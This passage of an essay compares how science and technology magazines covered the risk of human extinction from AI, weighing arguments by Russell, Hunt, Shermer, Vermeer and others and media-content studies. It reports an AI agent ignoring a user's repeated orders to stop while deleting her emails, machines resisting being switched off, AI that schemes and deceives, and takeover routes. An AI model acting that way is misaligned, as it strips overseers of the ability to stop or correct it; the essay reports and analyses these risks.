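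He proposed three design principles. The machine's only purpose should be to realize human values, it should start out uncertain what those values are, and it should learn about them by watching what people choose. The uncertainty protects the off switch, because a robot that was certain of its plan would gain nothing from the switch. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60 percent chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40 percent chance of losing 10. If it disables the switch and goes ahead, the expected gain is 2 points. If it leaves the switch alone and the owner stops the plan only when it is bad, the expected gain is 6.

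The calculation assumes that the owner can tell a good plan from a bad one, which gets harder as the machine gets cleverer. Russell acknowledged that people are also irrational and weak-willed and disagree with one another, so their choices are a poor guide to their values. He still thought the problem "feasible but not easy" and guessed that there were probably decades left to work on it.

Tamlyn Hunt, who studies consciousness at the University of California, Santa Barbara, is far more pessimistic. He had signed the open letter of March 2023, and he defended it that spring in Scientific American's *Here's Why AI May Be Extremely Dangerous*. He expected AI to start improving itself, perhaps within a few years. After that, he argued, people would lose control of it, because a superintelligent system would anticipate every defense they could think of. It wouldn't have to be conscious to be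 dangerous, just as a nuclear bomb doesn't. He wanted a halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, and thought governments could enforce one by shutting down the huge server farms that the training needs, which use a lot of power.

Around the end of 2023, Hunt went further in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. He argued that safety measures can offer only probable protection, not perfect protection, and that a superintelligence would find any hole. He concluded that safety research does harm because it lets companies carry on in the belief that someone will solve the problem in time. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose work Hunt relied on, told him that such research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1 percent to 2 percent. Hunt thought an increase from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was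 more likely.

Much of Hunt's conclusion that no defense will work follows from how he describes superintelligence, as something that defeats all defenses. His argument also requires the leap to superintelligence to happen "essentially overnight". If it takes years, people can find some of the holes in the defenses while the systems are still weak enough to correct. He wondered whether the leap had already happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and it hadn't. His point about false reassurance, that companies talk about safety to avoid stopping, doesn't depend on any of this. It oddly resembles Bender and Hanna's view that companies talk about extinction to avoid regulation.

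### Older doubts and newer systems

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, used to write a regular column for *Scientific American*. In his March 2017 piece, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, he gave his reasons for doubting the threat from AI, most of them borrowed from other people. He wrote that AI had developed slowly, so there was "plenty of time" to build fail-safe systems.

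Of all the doubts, that one has held up worst. In November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could handle tasks of about two hours and 42 minutes in tests by the evaluation group METR, compared with a few minutes for GPT-4, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*. The fail-safes have not improved as quickly. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), backed Coxon's warning in September 2026. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, Fortune (2026) reported. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected gradual progress and a safe outcome, warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon when he announced that he was joining OpenAI's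 nonprofit safety team, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

These forecasts concern future systems and could be wrong. Hubinger also wrote that the risk from present models is low, which Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* included. So Shermer's headline, which includes the word "yet", may still be right even though his reassurance was wrong.

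Shermer also quoted Eric Schmidt of Google, who expected people to notice an AI takeover and turn the computers off. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) describes a safety director at Meta who watched her own AI agent delete her emails in bulk while it ignored her repeated orders to stop. David Krueger runs an advocacy group and chose the example to alarm people, and losing email is far less serious than a takeover. But the example shows that a user can notice what an agent is doing and still fail to stop it by telling it to.

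In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued more directly against the idea of a takeover. They wrote that animals want to survive because natural selection favored those that did, and that intelligence helped primates win dominance. AI systems never went through natural selection, they argued, so they have no survival instinct. Female Asian elephants are very intelligent but live together without clear hierarchies, which suggests that intelligence can exist without an urge to dominate. They concluded that even in the worst case, the robots "will remain under our command".

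Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence doesn't produce a wish to dominate. But three years earlier, in the same magazine, Russell had explained why a machine could resist being switched off without such a wish, and they don't reply to him. Shermer's argument has the same gap. He suggested that a computer that "wants" something must have emotions, but Russell's coffee robot needs only a goal. *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017) replies to a longer version of Shermer's case and calls it a "jumble of misconstrued ideas", which is harsh but fair on this point.

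Safety also takes more than obedience. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it described the model as both its best aligned and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* explains that both can be true because a more capable model can do more harm when it fails.

Shermer also argued that doomsday requires a long chain of events, and that one failure anywhere would prevent it. This is logically sound. He quoted the engineer Alan Winfield, who listed five events: people build AI equal to a human, it comes to understand how it works, it improves itself into a superintelligence, it starts consuming resources, and nobody manages to shut it off. If each event had a 50 percent chance once the previous ones had happened, the risk would be about 3 percent. But the risk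 rises as the events happen, to 12.5 percent after the first two and 25 percent after the third.

So the argument now depends on how many of its links are in place, and people disagree about that. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of self-improvement in current AI but says it can't keep learning from experience, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says "we just are not actually there yet". El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) still challenges every link.

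The doubt about extinction that has held up best is whether AI would have the physical means to cause it. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, which is known for its work on nuclear strategy, teamed up with an engineer and a mathematician to study whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. He described the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American in May 2025.

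- Nuclear war: AI that launched all of the world's 12,000-odd warheads would probably still leave survivors, because people are too numerous and too spread out.
- Disease: a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably approach 100 percent, but AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.
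- Climate: carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough. A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would, and that is less than the mass of plastic people make in a year.

To cause human extinction, according to Vermeer, AI would have to adopt it as a goal, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help, hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed. He thought someone might build such an AI, perhaps by accident, and noted that developers had already seen AI that could scheme and deceive.

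The article is less reassuring than its subheading, which states that a little math shows extinction "wouldn't be that easy". The team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, but it found one plausible route and another that would be sufficient if AI could carry it out in secret. The team also counted only the death of every person. The study doesn't cover a permanent loss of control to AI with most people still alive, which would be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition.

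Vermeer opposes shutting AI down because he thinks it makes sense only for people who don't care much about AI's benefits. But someone can care a great deal about the benefits and still want to wait for them if waiting makes extinction less likely. Vermeer does want governments to reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the dangerous gases and improve pandemic monitoring. He also supports AI safety research, which would help against smaller harms too. Bender and Hanna could accept most of these measures.

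### What the reporters have covered

*Scientific American*'s reporters have written little about extinction. Béchard's author page lists 24 stories from late July to mid-December 2025, one of them about superintelligence. Others cover cats' visits to a litter box, AI-generated music and chatbots that sway voters.

In that story, Béchard starts with the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine would redesign itself repeatedly in an "intelligence explosion". Béchard asks how close AI has come to this. He answers that people still set the goals and decide which changes count as progress, but that the remaining gap could be small. The sources he names are mostly people at AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said in 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who said that AI was already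 improving "bits of the next AI". He identifies the doubters only as "some researchers". He treats runaway self-improvement as a real possibility and barely discusses what it might do to people.

Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, from April 2026, covers a model that Anthropic had refused to release to the public because of its hacking ability. Anthropic gave access to a small group of organizations so that they could repair their software first. The article cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that Mythos succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73 percent of the time. No model could do these tasks at all before April 2025. But the institute had tested Mythos against almost no defenses, which Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Center, compared to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper.

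Martin called Mythos "a big deal" but "unlikely to prove to be the end of the world." Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, said that many of his colleagues had expected roughly this, and that security officers and vendors have an incentive to stress the worst case. Scientific American's reporter describes experts as divided, but both outside experts quoted are on the calmer side. The alarm comes from Anthropic's website and from nervous banks. The danger the article describes is an attack by human hackers. It omits Anthropic's statement about alignment risk, which so struck the Institute for Security and Technology.

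Around the summer of 2026, Scientific American reported on a grant from OpenAI to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, for an international system to share warnings about biological threats from AI. *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons* is about the route to extinction that Vermeer's team found plausible, but in this case people, not AI, would use the weapon.

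## How Wired, The Atlantic and MIT Technology Review compare

*Scientific American* is unusual in having an official position on AI. *Wired* and *MIT Technology Review*, which cover technology, and *The Atlantic*, which covers politics and culture, publish their arguments about AI under writers' names. *The Atlantic*'s editors also write unsigned editorials, but mostly to endorse presidential candidates, such as Kamala Harris in 2024. Attributing a view on AI to *The Atlantic* as a whole is therefore even less reliable than attributing one to *Scientific American*, because *The Atlantic* has no editorial on AI to check the claim against.

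| Magazine | Owner | Unsigned editorial on AI risk | Agreement with an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wired* | Condé Nast | None known | OpenAI can show its articles in ChatGPT (August 2024) |
| *The Atlantic* | Emerson Collective (majority) | None known | OpenAI can show its articles in ChatGPT (May 2024) |
| *MIT Technology Review* | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | None known | None known for the magazine, but OpenAI helped found an MIT research consortium (February 2025) |

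### The summer of 2023

The three magazines reacted very differently to the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. *Wired* treated it as news. Will Knight's report was headlined *Runaway AI Is an Extinction Risk, Experts Warn*, and according to the subheading, industry leaders considered AI a threat "on par with" nuclear war or a pandemic.

That is stronger than what the leaders had signed. They had said that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside those dangers. Someone could accept that while thinking AI is much less likely than a nuclear war to kill anyone. The statement didn't mention runaway AI, so someone worried only about terrorists designing a virus with AI could have signed it. Editors usually write headlines, so this one is weak evidence of what Knight thought.

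*The Atlantic* published an attack on the statement three days after it appeared. In *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, better known as *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy*, Matteo Wong (2023) called the signers "the merchants of artificial intelligence" and pointed out that they had just spent weeks touring capitals to ask for limited regulation. Wong made the distraction argument two months before Emily Bender and Alex Hanna made it in *Scientific American*.

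Wong's theory explains Sam Altman's signature better than it explains Geoffrey Hinton's. Altman had a product to sell, while Hinton had just left Google to talk freely about AI's dangers.

*The Atlantic* also published articles that took the dangers of AI more seriously than Wong's did. Ross Andersen's *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, in the June 2023 issue, took seriously the possibility that automated command systems could start a nuclear war. His long profile of Altman, *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, followed that summer. It opens with Altman describing a dangerous AI that OpenAI had built and would never release. Wong regarded that sort of remark as advertising, while Andersen thought it worth investigating.

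*MIT Technology Review* asked why so many people had started talking about extinction. Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* listed some of those who had spoken up, including Hinton, the heads of leading AI companies, a California congressman and a former president of Estonia. A companion article, excerpted by the news site OODA Loop, observed that in six months public discussion had gone from chatbots writing sea shanties to human extinction, and that an extreme view had become mainstream. Both articles cited Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, who compared the fear to a ghost story.

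This is a good subject for a reporter, and the speed of the change did need explaining. But the way a belief spreads is weak evidence about whether it is true, since people also repeat correct warnings because others are repeating them.

*MIT Technology Review* had published a more direct argument about the danger in 2016, Oren Etzioni's *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*. Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had surveyed fellows of the field's main professional association, and 80 replied. None expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent expected it to take longer, and 25 percent said it would never happen.

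The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. They were right, because someone can expect superintelligence to take decades and still fear it, as Russell did. The exchange is still more useful than most of what these magazines published in 2023, because the two sides answered each other.

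### Nature takes a side

The research journal *Nature* took an official position on talk of extinction, which none of the magazines did. Its unsigned editorial of June 29, 2023, was headlined *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Springer Nature owned both *Nature* and *Scientific American* at the time.

The editors' first reason was that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. Their second was that the talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

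The claim about regulation could easily be backward. Governments heavily regulate nuclear material and dangerous viruses because they fear them. Fear of a rival country developing the technology first does discourage regulation, and it isn't clear in advance which fear will have more effect. The complaint about who dominates the conversation is fair, but it is a reason to invite other people to discuss extinction rather than to stop discussing it.

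In the same passage, *Nature*'s editors also warned that an arms race in AI-powered weapons was already under way and could end in "doomsday, perhaps". *Scientific American*'s editors, who had long campaigned against autonomous weapons, held a similar combination of views.

Within a month, the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly replied in *Nature and the Machines* (2023) that the editors of an influential journal should consider what happens if they are wrong, and that *Nature*'s editors hadn't. The world loses some attention and some useful technology if the editors worry too much about extinction, but it could lose everything if they worry too little. This argument doesn't show that the risk is large, and it works only if the chance of extinction is more than negligible. Without that condition, it would justify worrying about almost any imaginable disaster. But the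 editors would have had to argue that the chance was negligible, and calling the warnings "fearmongering" doesn't do that.

*Scientific American* published its own editorial on AI safety about ten weeks after *Nature*'s. Its editors didn't adopt the position of *Nature*, the most prestigious title at their parent company, Springer Nature. Whatever pressure Springer Nature later put on the magazine over Trump, the two editorials show no sign of a company line on AI.

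### What changed by 2025

Wong took a different tone in August 2025. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), he described Nate Soares and Dan Hendrycks, who each lead an organization that tries to prevent AI from wiping out humanity. Soares told him there was no time left to develop adequate technical safeguards. Wong also described "AI 2027", a detailed scenario by several researchers in which AI becomes all-powerful by 2027 and then kills everyone.

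The line under the headline described these voices as "more panicked—and harder to dismiss", according to a bibliographic record of Wong's article. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement Wong had mocked two years earlier. Wong still called these people "doomers" and noted their "rather dramatic flourish", but he was now reporting what they believed. In 2023 he had written mostly about what the companies stood to gain.

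The following month Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the research institute that Soares runs, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and calls for an international agreement to stop. *The Atlantic* ran a short version of the argument and a rebuttal by the science journalist Adam Becker. Becker called people who make such arguments "useful idiots" and said their predictions of doom help AI companies by confirming how powerful their products are. Both articles appear on a reading list by Kaste (2025), a correspondent for the US public radio network NPR. Becker's argument is close to Wong's position of 2023, so *The Atlantic* was now publishing the opposite view alongside that one.

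*Wired*'s Steven Levy interviewed Yudkowsky and Soares about the book for a signed column, *The Doomers Who Insist AI Will Kill Us All*. He asked whether they themselves expected to die because of AI, and both said yes. Levy found their scenarios too bizarre to believe but admitted he couldn't be sure they were wrong.

*MIT Technology Review* was more skeptical than it had been in 2023. In October 2025 it published Will Douglas Heaven's *How AGI Became the Most Consequential Conspiracy Theory of Our Time*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever a person can. Heaven argued that belief in AGI resembles a conspiracy theory because believers expect either salvation or doom and keep believing each time a predicted date for AGI passes.

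He has a point about the dates. The comparison with conspiracy theories is weaker on evidence, because the abilities of AI systems are public and researchers can measure them, while conspiracy theories don't usually come with test results. That year, for example, AI achieved a gold-medal score at the mathematics olympiad. That December the magazine also published Garrison Lovely's *The AI Doomers Feel Undeterred*, in which people who work on AI safety explained why a year of disappointment with some new models hadn't reassured them.

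The magazines' coverage of regulation was mostly about Trump. In the summer of 2025, Levy wrote *Trump's Anti-Bias AI Order Is Just More Bias*, criticizing the president's order that federal agencies buy only AI models without ideological bias. In January 2026, *MIT Technology Review* published Michelle Kim's *America's Coming War over AI Regulation*, about states' resistance to an order meant to discourage them from passing their own AI laws. In *The Atlantic*'s coverage of extinction, the nearest thing to a regulatory proposal came from Yudkowsky and Soares, who wanted much more than regulation. *Scientific American*'s editors were more specific than any of these writers about the laws they wanted, but only on deepfakes and privacy.

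### Money from AI companies

*The Atlantic* and the owner of *Wired* both signed agreements with OpenAI in 2024. ChatGPT can show their articles in its answers, with credit and links, and OpenAI gets permission to use their material at a time when other publishers were suing it for using theirs without permission. OpenAI is one of several companies that support research at MIT, but *MIT Technology Review* is editorially independent and doesn't license its articles through that arrangement.

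Readers have reason to be suspicious of such agreements, but it is hard to say what bias to expect. A magazine that wanted to please OpenAI would print more talk of extinction if, as Wong theorized in 2023, such talk is good publicity, but less if it frightens customers and legislators.

*The Atlantic*'s record doesn't fit either pattern well. It published Wong's attack a year before the agreement, and both an argument that AI threatens human extinction and Becker's rebuttal a year after it. On the day of the announcement, it ran an article by Damon Beres, its technology editor, that called the agreement a devil's bargain. The agreement clearly didn't stop the magazine from publishing criticism, though a handful of articles can't rule out subtler effects, such as writers not proposing some stories.

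The movement against AI extinction has financial backers too. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* complains that reporters rarely mention the billionaires who paid for it. It names Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, a former billionaire and convicted felon, and credits the three with the spread of hundreds of organizations. Moskovitz's philanthropy has funded the Center for AI Safety, for example. Readers should know this, just as they should know about OpenAI's agreements. The funding doesn't make the warnings false, and an organization that works to prevent extinction will naturally get its money from people who worry about it.

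### What larger samples show

A few well-chosen articles can show that a magazine has published an argument, but not how often. One reason is that searching for *Wired* articles about extinction produces a sample in which every article is about extinction.

Content analysis avoids this by collecting articles first and classifying them afterward. The largest such study of AI risk is *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos. They searched for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that used any of 41 terms related to AI, and managed to download 42,853 of them. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described harm from AI, summarize each harm and assign it to a category. That left 16,312 articles from 157 outlets in 27 countries.

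Of these articles, 50.6 percent mentioned harms to society, such as lost jobs and political deception. Legal harms, including bias and violations of privacy, came next at 32.9 percent. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 percent of all the articles and 6.7 percent of those from North America. Environmental harms appeared in only 1.9 percent, so *Scientific American*'s editorial on electricity looks more unusual than its mild proposals suggest.

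The 7.2 percent figure for existential risk is probably a little high. Allaham and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels against 1,060 harms that two of them had classified by hand. GPT-4o found 95 percent of the existential harms, but a quarter of the harms it labeled existential belonged in other categories. Correcting for both errors lowers the figure to about 5.7 percent, though this is rough because the check covered individual harms, not whole articles. The instructions printed in the study's appendix also mistakenly define existential threats as unequal access to AI, but GPT-4o seems to have applied the label based on its name instead of that definition.

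These numbers don't describe *Scientific American*. The researchers left out outlets that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check classes as "pro-science", a group that probably includes it. They also lost most of the remaining articles to paywalls and dead links.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, covers 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period, including 435 from *Wired* and 172 from *The Atlantic*. Neither *MIT Technology Review* nor *Scientific American* is among the largest US sources in the sample. The paper reports results by country and political leaning, not by outlet, so they can't show how *Wired* differs from *The Atlantic*.

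They can't show how often US outlets wrote about extinction either. Allaham and colleagues used different categories this time, and one of them, which appeared in 20 percent of US articles, combines AI that pursues its own goals with AI that doesn't work well. Within that category, right-leaning outlets tended to write about AI annihilating humanity, and left-leaning ones about chatbots whose safeguards break easily. The global study found a similar but small difference, with existential risk in 9.1 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 percent from left-leaning ones.

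A narrower study, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), found that language about danger became significantly more common after ChatGPT appeared. It counted words such as "risk", "harm" and "safe", so a sentence calling AI safe may also count as language about danger. The increase therefore shows that safety became a bigger topic, but not necessarily that journalists became more frightened.

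In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) had three graduate students code 208 articles on 40 variables. The articles appeared in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The coverage was mostly cautious and focused on present uses, but it was more positive when the only people quoted about an AI tool were its developers or sellers. The sample includes none of the magazines compared here, but the finding is a reason to check whom their reporters quote. *Scientific American*'s 2025 article on superintelligence, for example, relied mostly on people at AI companies.

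Magalhães and Smit studied three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarizes their finding that journalists often treated AI's arrival as unavoidable and only its course as uncertain. Magalhães thinks this served the interests of big technology companies because it left little room for people who wanted to refuse the technology. By that standard, an article can be at fault whether it predicts doom or abundance. The short version of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in *The Atlantic* avoids this fault because they think people can still choose not to build superintelligence.

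None of these studies measures the balance of *Wired*, *The Atlantic*, *MIT Technology Review* or *Scientific American*. Doing so would require a random sample of articles from each magazine. If 7 percent of a magazine's articles on AI risk mentioned extinction, a random sample of three would include none that did about 80 percent of the time, and estimating the share to within three percentage points would require nearly 300 articles. There is plenty of material to sample. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, found that about 10 percent of all stories in more than 1,600 English-language outlets mentioned AI between January 2025 and June 2026.

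The low share of articles about extinction may help to explain why Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 set off what Axios called an online panic. Millions of people were shocked to learn that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction, and that some put it at 10 or 20 percent or higher. Readers of these magazines could have known about this fear for years, but most people get their news elsewhere. If the pattern of 2022 to 2024 continued, more than nine in ten of the articles they saw about the dangers of AI were about something other than extinction.
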